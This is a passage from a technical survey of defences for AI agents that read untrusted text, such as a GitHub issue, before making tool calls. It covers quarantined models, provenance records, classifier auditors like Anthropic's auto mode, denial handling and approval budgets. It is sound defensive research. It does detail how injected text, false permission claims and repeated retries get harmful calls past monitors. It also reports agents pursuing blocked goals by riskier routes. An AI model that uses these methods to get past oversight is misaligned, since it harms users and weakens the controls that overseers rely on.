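A more capable model isn't necessarily harder to mislead. In Subramanian's test, a model's accuracy was a poor predictor of how well it resisted being misled. In Bronder's test, even Claude Opus 5 often accepted false facts when it had no tool for checking them. Giving a somewhat weaker auditor access to the project's original package list may help more with call C than replacing it with a stronger model.

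### Probes that look only for steering

Some systems have a model read the untrusted text to answer a narrower question, whether the text is an attempt to hijack the agent. Claude Code uses a probe on Anthropic's servers that scans tool results before the agent receives them. If a result looks like a hijacking attempt, the probe adds a warning for the agent to treat the content as suspect and keep to the user's request. Parker describes a classifier in Chrome that examines pages while the planner works. It prevents the planner from acting on content that the classifier identifies as an attempt to turn the planner against the user's goal.

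Neither model decides whether to approve a call. An attacker who deceives the probe avoids a warning but doesn't get any call approved. In Claude Code, the attacker's text would still have to mislead the agent into making a harmful call, and the classifier that doesn't see tool results would have to approve it. The probe can therefore read hostile text at much less risk than an auditor whose approval lets the call run.

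A probe has trouble with text that is supposed to direct the agent. Issue 41 is a repair request, and many honest issues give the exact command to run or file to change. A probe that flags every instruction would flag most of these issues, while one that flags only obvious hostility would miss a polite request to install a malicious package. It may also miss a false statement that contains no instruction, such as a claim that the maintainers have already approved the package. Parker acknowledges that Chrome's classifier can't catch everything that might influence the planner.

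A developer could also pass the probe's result to an auditor that never sees the issue. For call C, a warning would give the auditor a reason to deny an undeclared package. If there is no warning, the auditor shouldn't count that in the package's favour, because a carefully written false report would produce the same result as an honest one.

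## Auditors given restricted extracts and provenance records

A warning from a probe gives the auditor some information about issue 41 without showing it the stranger's words. A developer can supply other facts in the same way. A second model can read the issue and answer fixed questions about it, and ordinary code can record where a call's arguments came from and what the user has approved.

### From quarantined models to fixed questions

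Researchers first developed this approach to protect agents. In the dual-LLM pattern, which Simon Willison proposed in 2023, one model plans and calls tools without reading untrusted data, while a quarantined model with no tools reads it. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, expresses the plan as code, so untrusted data can supply values but can't rewrite the plan. CaMeL also attaches rules to data that limit where the data may go.

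FIDES hides only the parts of a tool result that would taint the agent's context. In a list of bank transactions, for example, the agent can still see the amounts and dates, but a variable replaces the description that a stranger wrote. Costa and colleagues show how an agent can work with hidden text when a user asks it to check three emails for a meeting request and create a calendar event if it finds one:

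1. The agent fetches the emails, and FIDES stores their text in a variable.
2. The agent asks the quarantined model whether the emails contain a meeting request, and allows only yes or no as an answer.
3. The agent reads the answer.
4. If the answer is yes, the quarantined model extracts the date, time and participants into a second variable.
5. The agent creates the event from the second variable without reading it.

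Constrained decoding enforces the limit in step 2. As the model writes its answer, the software running the model rules out every token that doesn't fit a permitted answer. Text planted in an email may still lead the model to choose the wrong answer, but it can't make the model write one that isn't permitted. Step 4 is much less restricted. Its output must have certain fields, but a stranger can still influence the text inside them.

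Costa and colleagues compared FIDES with a simpler agent that could pass variables to tools but couldn't open or query them. Both used GPT-4o with the policy check on. FIDES completed more office tasks (59.0% against 48.0%) and more Slack tasks (47.6% against 35.2%), but slightly fewer in travel and banking. Some of the simpler agent's successes came from guesses or lenient scoring. The researchers left constrained decoding out of the tested agent because most tasks didn't need it, so the results don't measure how useful it would be to limit answers to a few options.

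### Passing the answers to an auditor

Costa and colleagues built these questions for the agent, and giving the answers to an auditor would extend their design. The auditor would receive the user's request, the proposed call and the quarantined model's answers, but could not open the variable that holds the issue.

*Token-Flow Firewall* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes TokenWall, a system that comes fairly close to this design. Before data enters the agent's memory, reaches a tool or leaves the system, ordinary code prepares a short record. The record contains the data's source and destination, the tool's permissions, any warning signs that fixed rules have found, and a summary of what the user wants, based only on trusted sources. A small model, Qwen3-4B, reads the record and decides whether to allow the transfer, rewrite it, block it or ask the user. A larger model decides the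 difficult cases.

TokenWall's records also contain excerpts from the data, including passages that look like instructions, so an attacker's words can still reach the auditor. In a test with 88 attacks, 11 succeeded against TokenWall and about 13 against the best rival system. TokenWall involved a person in 33.0% of the attack cases, compared with 69.3% for the rival, and let 37 of 38 harmless cases run without asking anyone. These figures cover the whole system, including the fixed rules and the larger model, so they don't isolate the effect of the short record.

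*Explanation-Bound Tool Execution for AI Agents* (2026) describes a gateway that is stricter about raw text. It compares the agent's stated reasons for a call with facts the gateway has established independently, such as the tool's properties and the current policy. The gateway's evidence record rejects any field explicitly marked as raw content. The tests checked only the record's structure, so they don't show whether untrusted text could enter through another field.

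### The limit on what an answer can carry

A choice among k options carries at most log₂ k bits of information. If a developer sets n questions with k₁, k₂, …, kₙ options, the number of possible sets of answers is

K = k₁ × k₂ × … × kₙ,

and the answers together carry at most log₂ K bits. Four yes-or-no questions have 2⁴ = 16 possible sets of answers, or 4 bits. By contrast, a free answer of 50 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 has 100,000⁵⁰ possibilities, or about 830 bits.

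This limit makes the auditor much easier to test. The approvable set of an auditor that reads the issue is S(u, t), and nobody can test every possible text t. If the auditor receives only a set of answers q, its approvable set is S(u, q), and the blocked calls that can run for any text satisfy

R(u, t) ⊆ the union of S(u, q) over all K possible values of q.

Four yes-or-no questions have 16 possible sets of answers, so a developer can test a harmful call against all of them. If the auditor denies the call every time, no wording in the issue can get that call approved, except through random variation between reviews. A test of 1,000 harmful calls needs 16,000 reviews, plus repeats to measure the random variation. Adding "can't tell" as a third option raises the number of sets to 81, which is still manageable, and gives the quarantined model an alternative to guessing.

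For the result to hold, the developer has to write the questions before the agent reads the issue, because a tainted agent could otherwise put the stranger's text into a question. Ordinary code has to reject any answer outside the permitted options. The auditor must not open the hidden text or keep a history that lets untrusted text build up across reviews. The developer also still has to vary the wording of the harmful calls, because a tainted agent can choose that wording.

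The stranger can still cause a false answer, and a single false "yes" may be enough to get a malicious package approved.

### Two questions about call C

For call C, the developer might have the quarantined model answer whether the issue reports that a missing component causes the crash, and whether it names the package the agent wants to install. These two yes-or-no answers give the auditor four possible inputs.

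| Missing component reported? | This package named? | What may have happened | Sensible verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | The agent chose the package without support from the issue | Deny |
| No | Yes | The issue asks for a package but doesn't connect it to a missing component | Deny |
| Yes | No | The agent chose a package itself or got the name wrong | Deny, or ask the user |
| Yes | Yes | The issue supports the installation | Depends on other evidence |

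The answers can expose mistakes by the agent, such as confusing two packages with similar names. They also prevent the stranger from arguing with the auditor or claiming that the maintainers gave permission. But a stranger who invents a plausible crash report gets the same two answers as an honest reporter, so an auditor that approves whenever both answers are yes will let the malicious package through.

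A better question would use the issue only to direct a check of trusted data. In a project with 30 source files, the quarantined model could choose the file that the crash report points to, or "none", which gives 31 options and just under 5 bits of information. Ordinary code could then check whether that file, as it was before the agent read the issue, used a component that the project hasn't declared. If the stranger lies about the file, the check will probably find nothing and the auditor will deny the call. The auditor would still need trusted information about the package itself.

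### Where each argument came from

A provenance record lists the source of each argument in a call. The auditor can use it to see which parts of the call a stranger may have chosen, without reading the stranger's text. For issue 41, the record might contain the following entries.

| Call | Argument | Recorded source | What it means for the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: push the parser fix | Branch | Project settings from before the run | The stranger didn't choose the destination |
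| A | Edited code | The agent, after it read issue 41 | The stranger may have influenced the edit, as the task requires |
| B: send the secrets | Recipient | Body of issue 41 | The stranger chose where the data goes |
| B | Attachment | The project's file of secrets | The call would send confidential data |
| C: install the package | Package name | Body of issue 41 | The stranger chose which program to install |

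The record gives the auditor enough reason to deny call B. It could also settle the earlier case of "job abc123" by showing that the name came from the cluster's list of jobs. But it doesn't settle call C, because a genuine package and a malicious one would have the same entry. The record should refer to sources by system-assigned identifiers, such as "issue 41, body", because a stranger can write a misleading title or file name.

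In *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that a policy should check each argument of a tool call separately. In their example, a user asks an agent to summarise a web page and email the summary to the user's boss. The page has to influence the body of the email, but it should never determine the recipient. A rule that applies to the call as a whole must either block the harmless email or allow an attack that changes the recipient.

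Their system, PACT, gives each argument one of six roles: target, command, credential, content, selector (which object to act on) or control (a setting that changes the tool's behaviour). Each value v also carries a tag with its sources O, its trust level τ and any requirements B that it still has to meet. When the system combines two values, the tags merge as follows:

merge(⟨O₁, τ₁, B₁⟩, ⟨O₂, τ₂, B₂⟩) = ⟨O₁ ∪ O₂, min(τ₁, τ₂), B₁ ∪ B₂⟩.

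When values are combined, the result keeps all their sources and unmet requirements and takes the lowest of their trust levels. Before a call runs, ordinary code checks that each argument is trusted enough for its role, has no forbidden source and has no unmet requirements. At PACT's most detailed setting, a trusted procedure can waive a failed requirement for one role, while the record keeps the value's original sources. An auditor could serve as that procedure, but the waivers would then depend on its judgement.

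Fan and colleagues tested PACT on AgentDojo. The table gives the percentage of harmless tasks that agents completed using the study's three strongest models.

| Agent's model | No defence | CaMeL | PACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-max | 46.4 | 29.9 | 38.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 46.4 | 28.9 | 42.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 59.8 | 30.9 | 46.4 |

Both defences stopped all the attacks on these models. However, there were only 27 attack tasks, and the two Qwen models failed on just one even without a defence. The test is therefore better evidence for PACT's advantage over CaMeL in preserving useful work than for an improvement in security.

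PACT made no errors in a separate set of 17 constructed scenarios, for which the researchers supplied perfect provenance records. FIDES and CaMeL did much worse, but the researchers tested simplified reimplementations of them. The paper also treats FIDES as judging only whole calls, whereas Costa and colleagues describe a FIDES policy that requires a trusted recipient but allows an untrusted message.

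Perfect provenance records are hard to produce. PACT looks for exact matches between arguments and earlier data, applies fixed rules to common transformations, and uses a language model for the rest. On 20 real tools, it correctly identified an argument's source 77.4% of the time and its role 87.1%. Such errors could be serious for an auditor that relies on the record, because a value from a stranger might appear to come from the user. In another controlled test, PACT stopped all the attacks when it tracked sources across several tool calls, but only 80% when it didn't.

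Even a perfect provenance record can't show that an argument's content is safe. PACT doesn't protect against harmful text in a permitted email body, or against an agent that chooses a dangerous tool and fills in only trusted values.

### Hiding whatever the record leaves out

*RTBAS* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) keeps mistakes in a provenance record from becoming security failures. Before the agent chooses its next call, a screener decides which parts of the conversation the agent needs. RTBAS combines the labels of those parts and hides everything whose label is more restrictive. The agent proposes a call from what remains. If the call violates the policy under the combined label, RTBAS asks the user.

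Suppose the agent is about to create a new branch before repairing the parser. If the screener classifies this step as independent of issue 41, RTBAS hides the issue and anything the agent derived from it. The record that the agent didn't use the issue is then accurate, because the agent had no access to it. If the screener wrongly leaves out something the agent needs, the task may fail. If it includes too much, the user gets an unnecessary request for approval. Neither mistake lets a prohibited call run without the user's approval, as long as the original labels are correct.

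Zhong and colleagues built the screener in two ways:

- A language model reads the conversation, in which markers number each part, and lists the parts that the next step depends on.
- A small neural network estimates the same thing from attention scores, which indicate how strongly each part of the input affects a model's output. The scores come from a small open model, because the companies behind the large commercial models don't reveal their internal values. This screener classified 81% of its test examples correctly.

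The language-model screener reads untrusted text, so an attacker may be able to mislead it. But it affects the agent mainly through the label it produces. With two integrity levels and two confidentiality levels, there are four possible labels, so each decision carries at most 2 bits.

On 629 attack cases from AgentDojo, both versions stopped every attack that violated the policy. One attack was not tracked because the planted text was in a message labelled as the user's own. Under attack, the language-model version completed less than 1% fewer tasks than an undefended agent, and the attention version about 3% fewer. Without attacks, they completed 10% and 7.4% fewer. They completed only 22% and 33% of Slack tasks, which often require the agent to act on the contents of an untrusted website. The test refused every suspicious call, so a user who approved some of them could recover part of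 the loss.

Zhong and colleagues also wrote 37 tasks involving private data. A system that asked about every call made unnecessary requests in 29.7% of the tasks. The language-model screener reduced this to 8.1% and the attention screener to 16.2%. Each screener failed to make a necessary request in 10.8% of the tasks. The language-model screener identified exactly the right categories of private data for about 70% of calls, so its records would often mislead an auditor if RTBAS didn't also hide the omitted data.

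On banking tasks, the language-model version of the screening raised the average time from 4.4 to 9.7 seconds and the cost from about 1.5 to 3.2 cents. The screening mainly helps an auditor by reducing the number of reviews, because calls that don't depend on untrusted data can run without one. Calls A and C depend on issue 41, so they would still need a decision.

### Taking permission from trusted records

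A false claim of permission is dangerous because many models treat it like a real one. *AIRGuard* (2026) therefore ignores any authorisation whose stated issuer comes from a web page or tool output, on the principle that untrusted resources "cannot mint authority". It also makes real authorisations expire after a set time or number of steps, or when the task ends.

Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) apply the same principle in *LeanGuard*, a system that checks every tool call against a policy written in Lean, a programming language for machine-checked proofs. The policy engine takes its facts from the application's database and a log of earlier events. In one example, text planted in a tool result leads a shop's agent to charge a price difference to the attacker's gift card. LeanGuard denies the call because the customer hasn't confirmed it and the card isn't on the customer's account.

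When a call needs confirmation, the application shows the user the exact arguments on a confirmation screen. Like a ruling in APPA, the confirmation covers one exact call and works only once, but it also applies only to the current state of the database. LeanGuard marks it as used before the tool runs, so the agent can't reuse it even if the first call's outcome is unknown.

The researchers prove that the engine allows a call only if the facts it receives satisfy the written policy. The proof doesn't cover mistakes in the policy or in those facts. In their tests on customer-service tasks, a separate model simulated the confirmation screen and sometimes recorded a confirmation incorrectly. A real application would need a screen or button that the agent can't operate.

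Sankar and colleagues tested five Qwen models on these tasks. Without LeanGuard, the agents made at least 33 calls that changed data in violation of the policy, compared with none when LeanGuard was used. Task success fell from 72.7% to 70.9% when LeanGuard also explained its denials, a difference small enough to be due to chance. With explanations, the agents later met the missing requirement for 48 of 526 denied actions, compared with 34 of 620 without them. In a separate replay of denied calls, LeanGuard found a permitted version for 88 of the 252 calls it had denied because of an argument's value.

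On another benchmark, LeanGuard reduced the success rate of attacks planted in data from 22.3% to 3.8%. Completion of harmless tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%, because the researchers had given the agents read-only permission. The telecom tasks are a fairer test because they rarely required the agent to change anything. On these tasks, completion stayed at about 75%, while the success rate of attacks placed directly in the agent's instructions fell from 55.1% to 2.4%.

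LeanGuard decides with code rather than an auditor model, but an auditor could receive the same records. For call C, the records would show whether the programmer had confirmed that exact package, and the auditor could ignore every claim of permission in the issue.

### When a model checks data flow

An auditor may perform badly on rules about data flow even when it has plenty of information. In June 2026, DAPLab, a research group at Columbia University, tested this with an agent that prepares tax returns. The agent copies business expenses from a table of receipts into a table of deductions. Under US law, only 50% of the cost of a meal is deductible, so the auditor has to know which deductions came from receipts for meals.

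The researchers gave two frontier models (GPT-5.5 and a Claude Opus model) a description of the rule, the agent's database query and its results. Each test contained five queries that followed the rule and five that broke it. Neither model exceeded 50% accuracy at any level of reasoning effort. GPT-5.5 did better than Opus only because it rejected every query.

The experiment was small and used one rule, and the group that ran it was presenting its own alternative. The models didn't receive a record linking each deduction to its receipt, so the test doesn't show how an auditor with good provenance records would perform. The result suggests that an auditor can't reliably work out those links for itself.

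The group's alternative, Data Flow Control, adds the rule to the database query. As the query runs, the database compares each deduction with its receipt and removes any deduction that breaks the rule. In one test, this increased query time from 100 to 100.11 milliseconds. The system currently covers data that moves between database tables, and the researchers are working to extend it to tool calls.

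A rule in Data Flow Control can also call a language model to judge, for example, whether a receipt's description looks like a meal. The model answers only that question, while the database tracks the receipts and enforces the 50% limit. A stranger who wrote the description could still mislead the model about that receipt, but couldn't change the limit or link the deduction to a different receipt.

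## How the auditor reaches a verdict and what a denial triggers

The agent requested calls A, B and C after reading issue 41, so an auditor that checked only whether the stranger's text had influenced them would reach the same result for all three. To distinguish the push from the password leak, the auditor has to check whether the user authorised each call.

### Influence and authorisation

Suppose a user asks an agent to transfer money to Alice but doesn't give her account number. The agent looks the number up with a banking tool and makes the transfer. It couldn't have made the transfer without the tool's answer, but the user chose Alice as the recipient. If text planted in a tool's output had changed the recipient to Mallory, the transfer would also depend on tool output, but the user wouldn't have authorised it.

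*Influence Is Not Authority* uses this example to examine guardrails that judge a call by what influenced it. One such guardrail removes each source from the agent's context in turn and estimates how much that source supported the proposed call. It then subtracts the untrusted sources' support from the user's and treats a low result as a sign of attack.

The researchers built two versions of each of 24 cases. In one, the user's request contained a value that the call needed, such as an account number. In the other, a legitimate tool supplied the same value. The call, its effect and the user's permission stayed the same, but the score moved towards the attack range in all 24 cases when the tool supplied the value, with both Llama and Gemma. With the dividing line at zero, this harmless change turned approvals into warnings in 20 cases with Llama and 18 with Gemma.

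On average, calls that the user hadn't authorised scored lower than the authorised versions, but moving a value into a tool result lowered the score more than removing the authorisation did. A threshold that flagged none of the authorised calls caught only 12 of 48 unauthorised ones with Llama and 18 of 48 with Gemma. The cases were artificial, and the researchers had to rebuild the scoring method from its published description, so the original system might do somewhat better.

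AgentWatcher, a guardrail in which a model applies written rules to the influential text, made a related mistake. When the outside text agreed with the user's request, it flagged 4 of 24 authorised calls and 21 of 24 unauthorised ones. When the text conflicted with the request, it flagged all 48 calls, authorised or not. It would therefore have stopped even an agent that had correctly ignored a planted instruction and carried on with its task. Someone who planted such an instruction might be able to get harmless calls blocked even if they couldn't get a harmful one approved.

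A third system, AttriGuard, shows that results also depend on which calls reach the auditor. It compares each call with the one the agent proposes when outside text has less influence. If the two match, the call runs without further review. Otherwise it goes to a second check, which blocked 85% of the unauthorised calls it received and 66% of the authorised ones. But 138 of 240 unauthorised calls never reached that check, compared with 70 of 240 authorised calls. Overall, AttriGuard blocked 36.3% of the unauthorised calls and 47.1% of the authorised ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

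### Auto mode's order of checks

At launch, the documentation for auto mode from Anthropic gave three grounds for blocking a call: it goes beyond the task, it targets infrastructure that the classifier doesn't recognise as trusted, or hostile content seems to have prompted it. The last ground concerns influence, which the classifier can only guess at because it receives no tool results. Most of its instructions, as Anthropic describes them, concern effects and authorisation:

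1. The classifier works out what the action would really do, including any script that it runs. It treats several commands chained together as one action.
2. It compares the action with the block rules. The defaults of March 2026 contained more than twenty, against destroying or leaking data, weakening security, trusting outside code or services without good reason, and bypassing review or interfering with other people's work.
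3. It looks for an exception that permits the action anyway, such as the one for packages that the project already declares.
4. It considers whether the user authorised the action, and then decides.

Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* describes a later version with two kinds of block rule, soft denials and hard denials. An exception or a sufficiently explicit request can lift a soft denial, but nothing can lift a hard one. The built-in hard denial covers data theft.

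Suppose the agent's push for issue 41 fails because a colleague has added work to the same branch. The agent then proposes a force-push, which would overwrite the colleague's work. A soft denial covers force-pushes, and the exception for ordinary pushes doesn't apply. "Fix issue 41" doesn't mention overwriting anything, so the classifier should block the call. If the programmer then writes "force-push this branch", the classifier should allow it, because the message describes that exact action.

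An organisation can add its own rules, but an individual developer can add an exception that overrides a soft denial, though not a hard one. The classifier reads even a hard denial as a sentence in plain language and could misjudge whether it applies. Only a deny rule in Claude Code's ordinary permission settings guarantees that a matching call can't be approved, because code enforces the rule before the call reaches the classifier. Other fixed checks work in a similar way. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, no mode automatically approves a command that deletes certain critical folders, even the mode that skips nearly all other checks.

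The rules also change between versions. In March 2026, the defaults blocked pushes directly to a project's main branch. The current defaults allow pushes to any branch of the repository except those with names such as "production" or "release", which the classifier judges individually. A company that tested the classifier's verdicts in spring would need to test them again.

### Vague requests taken as consent

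When auto mode's classifier wrongly approves a harmful call, it has usually detected the danger. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier mistook something the user had said for permission. For example, a user asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change), and the classifier treated this as permission for a force-push. It also sometimes treated approval of one action as permission for a similar action later.

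Anthropic warned in its launch announcement that risky actions might get through when the user's intent was ambiguous. It has tried to correct this by changing the classifier's prompt, but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. This isn't surprising, because people delegate in general terms. A user who writes "Fix issue 41" doesn't mention editing a file, running the tests or pushing a branch, and an auditor that required explicit permission for each step would block nearly everything. The current rules require a specific request only when an action matches a soft denial, which seems a reasonable compromise.

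This mistake can happen without an attacker, so keeping tainted text away from the classifier can't prevent it. An attacker could still benefit from it, because a vague request enlarges the approvable set S(u) and gives a tainted agent more calls to choose from.

A developer could require the auditor to quote the user's words that authorise a risky action. Ordinary code could then check that the quotation comes from the user's messages. This would prevent an auditor like Codex's reviewer from mistaking a stranger's claim for the user's permission. It wouldn't stop the auditor from reading too much into "clean up the PR", but it would make that error easier for a person to find.

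### How sure an auditor should be

The auditor can rarely be certain that a call is harmless, so it needs some limit on the risk it accepts. Let p be the probability that the call is harmful, H the cost if a harmful call runs, and B the cost of blocking a harmless one. Approving the call has an expected cost of pH, and blocking it has an expected cost of (1 − p)B. The auditor should therefore approve when pH < (1 − p)B, which is the same as

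p < B / (B + H).

If a harm is 500 times as bad as a wrongful block, the auditor should block any call whose probability of harm is above 1/501, or about 0.2%. An auditor that is 99% sure a call is harmless should therefore still block it, because the remaining 1% is above that limit.

The limit depends on what the call could do. With invented costs, the three calls for issue 41 might have the following limits.

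| Call | Cost of harm, in wrongful blocks | Highest acceptable probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| A: push the parser fix | 10 | 9.1% |
| B: send the file of secrets | 10,000 | 0.01% |
| C: install the package | 500 | 0.2% |

A hard denial effectively sets the limit to zero for a whole class of calls. The auditor then doesn't have to estimate p, but it must still recognise that a call belongs to the class.

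The harm from a wrongful block, B, depends largely on what happens next. When the agent finds another route within seconds, B is small and the auditor can be strict, but B is much larger if the denial ends a task that was supposed to run overnight. Reducing B to a tenth of its value in the example lowers the limit for call C from 0.2% to 0.02%.

The auditor's third option is to ask a person. If Q is the loss from asking a question and the person always answers correctly, the auditor should ask whenever Q is less than both pH and (1 − p)B. With B = 1, H = 500 and Q = 0.1, it should ask when p, the probability of harm, is between 0.02% and 90%. The range shrinks if people answer carelessly.

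The rule is hard to apply because language models don't reliably distinguish a 0.2% risk from a 2% risk. However, a developer can check an auditor's approvals as a group. If people examine 1,500 randomly chosen approvals and find no harmful calls, the developer can be about 95% confident that fewer than 0.2% of approved calls are harmful. That figure is an average, so a small group of approved calls could still be much riskier.

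### Two-stage review in auto mode

A cautious auditor produces many false denials. Anthropic reduces them by having the same classifier model review a call again after blocking it. In the first review, the model answers only yes or no and is told to block if in doubt. In the second, it is asked to reason carefully before it decides. The two prompts differ only in their final instruction, so Anthropic can reuse most of the processing from the first review.

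Anthropic published these results in March 2026.

| Test set | Error | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real calls by Anthropic employees' agents | False denials | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | False approvals | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | False approvals | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage reviews only calls that the first stage flagged, so it can release a call but can't catch one that the first stage missed. In the test on real calls, the first stage flagged about 850 and the second released about 810, or 95%. The second stage released about 11% of the overeager actions that the first stage had caught, and 4% of the attempted leaks. It therefore distinguishes harmful calls from harmless ones fairly well, but each harmful call it releases is another false approval.

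The 17% figure is uncertain because it corresponds to about 9 of only 52 cases, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 9% to 30%. The equivalent interval for the synthetic leaks is narrower, at 4.4% to 7.3%, though synthetic attempts may differ from real ones. The first stage's 6.6% doesn't correspond to a whole number of the 52 cases, possibly because Anthropic averaged several runs. Anthropic also used these cases to tune the first stage, so the 6.6% may make it look somewhat better than it is.

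The second stage is worth using only if harmful calls are rare enough. Suppose that 100 of every 100,000 reviewed calls are harmful and that H = 500B. At the rates for real calls and overeager actions, the second stage releases about 8,100 harmless calls, which avoids a loss of 8,100B. It also lets through about 10 more harmful calls, which adds about 5,200B of harm, so using it is better overall. If 200 of the 100,000 calls are harmful, the added harm rises to about 10,400B, and the developer would do better to block everything the first stage flags. The break-even point is about one harmful call in 640. An agent that has just read untrusted text may well exceed that rate, so a developer could use the second stage for ordinary calls and omit it for the most dangerous calls made when the context contains untrusted data.

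### Two-stage review with other models

Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?*, tested a similar reviewer built on four other models. An API router passes messages between an agent and the company that runs its model. A malicious router can add a harmful tool call to the model's reply, and the agent then treats the call as its own decision.

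The researchers wrote 400 harmful calls and inserted each into three coding tasks, for 1,200 runs per setting. The reviewer received a short description of the task, the recent calls and the proposed call. Its first stage leaned strongly towards blocking and ignored exceptions and the user's intent. The second stage could apply exceptions, but could reverse a block only with the user's explicit confirmation.

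The table shows results for the most obvious form of tampering, where the router replaced the model's whole reply, and the subtlest, where it blended the harmful call into a newly generated one.

| Reviewer | Harmful calls denied, reply replaced (%) | Harmful calls denied, call blended in (%) | Share of denials that were wrong, call blended in (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 64.4 | 39.8 | 25.9 |
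| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 62.1 | 39.1 | 14.3 |
| Kimi-2.7 Code | 49.9 | 44.4 | 51.7 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 64.0 | 50.8 | 19.6 |

The last column shows the percentage of denied calls that were harmless, which was about half for Kimi. This is different from the false-denial rate, which is the percentage of harmless calls that were denied.

These reviewers missed far more than Anthropic's classifier did in its own tests, but the tests differ too much for a direct comparison. A quarter of the harmful calls introduced faulty code, which is harder to recognise than password theft. File edits never reached the reviewer, and 49 of the 400 harmful calls were edits, so a perfect reviewer could have denied only about 88%. The exact percentages are also uncertain because there were only three coding tasks and no repeated runs.

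Fu and colleagues also tested the agents' built-in permission modes, including auto mode in Claude Code. None of them blocked any harmful calls, because the review requests passed through the same malicious router. Even a good auditor can't protect an agent if an attacker can change the verdict on its way back. The four reviewers in the table instead connected directly to their providers.

### What the agent does after a denial

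When Claude Code denies a call, it gives the agent the reason instead of the tool's result and tells it to look for a safer approach without trying to get around the block. According to OpenAI, Codex also tells the agent not to pursue the same outcome indirectly. The reason helps an honest agent correct its call. For example, if the classifier denies the force-push for issue 41, the agent can combine its fix with the colleague's work and make an ordinary push.

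But an agent's next attempt can be worse than its first. In an incident Anthropic describes, an agent couldn't upload a report to an internal drive, so it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode denied the second attempt and asked the user what to do. Although the classifier didn't block the first upload, the incident shows why every alternative needs its own review.

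*Influence Is Not Authority* reports what AttriGuard's agents did after their calls were blocked, in runs where outside text conflicted with the user's request. The agent later completed the action the user wanted in 12 of 13 runs with a blocked unauthorised call, but in none of the 9 runs with a blocked authorised call. These runs came from only 14 tasks, but they suggest that a false denial can do much more harm than forcing a retry, which makes B larger in the cost rule.

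The same experiments exposed a fault in the tested version of AttriGuard. An intervention could cause the next calls to run without the usual check. This happened to 18 of 168 sensitive calls. Developers therefore need to test the calls that follow a denial as well as the denial itself.

### Stopping rules

A tainted agent may keep requesting harmful calls, and the auditor may eventually approve one. Claude Code and Codex both stop the agent after repeated denials.

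| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Denials in a row | 3 | 3 |
| Overall limit | 20 in a session | 10 in the last 50 reviews of a turn |
| What happens | The user takes over approvals. If no user is present, the process ends | Codex ends the agent's turn with a warning |

In Codex, any verdict other than a denial resets the count of consecutive denials, so an agent that mixes harmless and harmful calls may reach only the overall limit. That limit restricts how frequent denials can be, so a long turn could contain more than ten denials.

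If the auditor misses 7% of harmful calls, as auto mode's classifier did on Apollo Research's synthetic attacks, and the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of n tries succeeds is 1 − 0.93ⁿ. That is 7% for one try, 20% for three and 77% for twenty. A limit of three tries therefore prevents most of the successes that twenty would allow.

In practice, repeated tries are correlated, because an auditor that recognises one version of a harmful call will probably recognise the next. As an invented example, suppose the auditor always approves 5% of harmful calls and has about a 2% chance of approving each of the others on any given try. Its average miss rate is still 7%, but the chance that at least one of twenty tries succeeds is only about 38%. If repeating a call never changed the verdict, that chance would stay at 7%.

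*Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* provides some evidence of this effect, though for a different kind of defence, which combined marks on untrusted text with a detector. In tests on a small Qwen model, the attacker's best approach succeeded in 21% of first tries. If every task had carried the same risk, at least one of ten independent tries would have succeeded about 90% of the time. The paper instead estimated 38%, because the risk differed greatly between tasks. It calculated this figure from the success rate on each task, without running ten consecutive tries. With only 13 tasks, the interval is wide, from 15% to 61%.

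A stopping rule is practical only if false denials are rare. At auto mode's false-denial rate of 0.4%, a session would reach an expected twenty false denials after about 5,000 harmless reviewed calls. With the first stage alone, the rate is 8.5%, and it would take only about 235 calls. False denials are probably correlated, so an agent that repeats one misunderstood but harmless call could reach the limit of three quickly. Handing the decision to the user is then much less disruptive than ending the task.

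### A fixed budget for approvals

Unlike a stopping rule, which counts denials, an approval budget counts requests for approval. Once the agent has used up its allowance, ordinary code denies every further request. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* recommends such a budget on the basis of a simulation in which the attacker fully controls the agent and tries every available attack. The simulated human reviewer catches 90% of harmful calls at first, but fewer as the workload grows and the requests continue.

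The table shows the results when the reviewer is the only barrier.

| Requests allowed per task | Harmless tasks completed (%) | Attacks that achieved a severe action (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.4 | 17.3 |
| 2 | 99.4 | 37.4 |
| 4 | 99.5 | 73.2 |
| 8 | 99.5 | 97.8 |
| No limit | 99.5 | 100.0 |

An auditor model doesn't get tired, so part of the simulated decline wouldn't apply to it. But even when the researchers removed the effects of workload and repetition, 92.6% of the attacks without a budget achieved a severe action, because a fallible reviewer had to answer so many requests. With a strict rule-based monitor in front of the reviewer, no severe action got through at any budget, so the monitor protected much better than the budget did.

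The paper's experiments with two real Qwen models tested monitors and prompt-based defences. They did not test a reviewer or a budget, so the argument for a budget depends on the simulation and on the arithmetic of repeated tries.

Budgets may stop more harmless tasks in real work than they did in the simulation. The simulated tasks needed one to three calls each, whereas AgentBouncer's arbiter decided an average of 7.8 requests per coding task. A budget of one or two would stop many coding tasks, and a budget of eight had almost no effect in the simulation. A separate budget for each kind of call might work better. For issue 41, a developer could allow several pushes to the working branch but only one package installation.

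### Timeouts and overrides

An auditor can also fail to answer in time. Codex reports a timeout separately from a denial, with a message to the agent that a timeout alone doesn't prove the action is unsafe. Otherwise the agent might treat a timeout as a denial and abandon a harmless step. But a timeout isn't evidence of safety either, so the call should stay blocked until the auditor or the user decides.

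Users need a way to correct false denials. Codex keeps up to ten recent denials for a user to override, one retry at a time. According to OpenAI, the reviewer can still deny the retry if the policy doesn't let users permit that kind of action. In Claude Code, a user can lift a soft denial by sending a message that names the action. After a hard denial, Anthropic requires the user to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

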